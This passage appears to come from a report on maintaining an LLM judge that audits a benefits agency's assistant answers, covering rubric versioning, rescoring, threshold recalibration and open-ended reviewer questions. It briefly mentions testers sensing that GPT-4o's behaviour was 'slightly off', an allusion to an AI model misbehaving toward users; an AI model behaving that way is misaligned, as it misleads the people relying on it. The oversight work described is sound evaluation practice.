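2. Give the rubric a new version number and record what prompted the change. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a set of templates for documenting AI judges, also asks teams to define new criteria and explain how they validated them.
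3. Rescore old outputs with the new version, and have people check the audited ones again, because the old labels don't show whether the deadline was there.
4. Measure the judge's error rates on the new criterion and recalibrate the thresholds. Scores from ten and eleven criteria are not comparable, even if the pass mark stays at 0.85.
5. Keep asking reviewers an open question, such as "Is anything wrong with this answer, or missing from it?", before they see the rubric or the judge's verdict.

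Rescoring old answers with the new rubric prevents a misleading trend. With the veto in place, about 118 of the 8,321 answers released unread each day are still defective, or 1.4%. The rate in the agency's old reports was 1.2%, so quality would seem to have fallen slightly. But the old answers have a defect rate of 3.2% under the new rubric, so the revision cut the rate by more than half.

Rescoring can also help people who have already received a bad answer. Over the previous 30 days, the agency released 5,400 answers that lacked only the deadline, without anyone reading them first. The judge would flag about 4,860 of them and wrongly flag roughly 5,000 answers that did include the deadline. If the deadline hasn't passed, the agency can send the date to everyone who received a flagged answer and whose contact details it has, without first checking who needs it.

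The open question lets reviewers record a doubt they can't yet turn into a criterion, as when some OpenAI testers felt that GPT-4o's behaviour was slightly off. The agency can also use what they record to judge roughly when to stop searching. If reviewers read 299 randomly chosen answers without raising a new kind of objection, the agency can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of answers contain a new fault that those reviewers would notice. The agency has to restart the count after a change to the assistant or the benefit rules.
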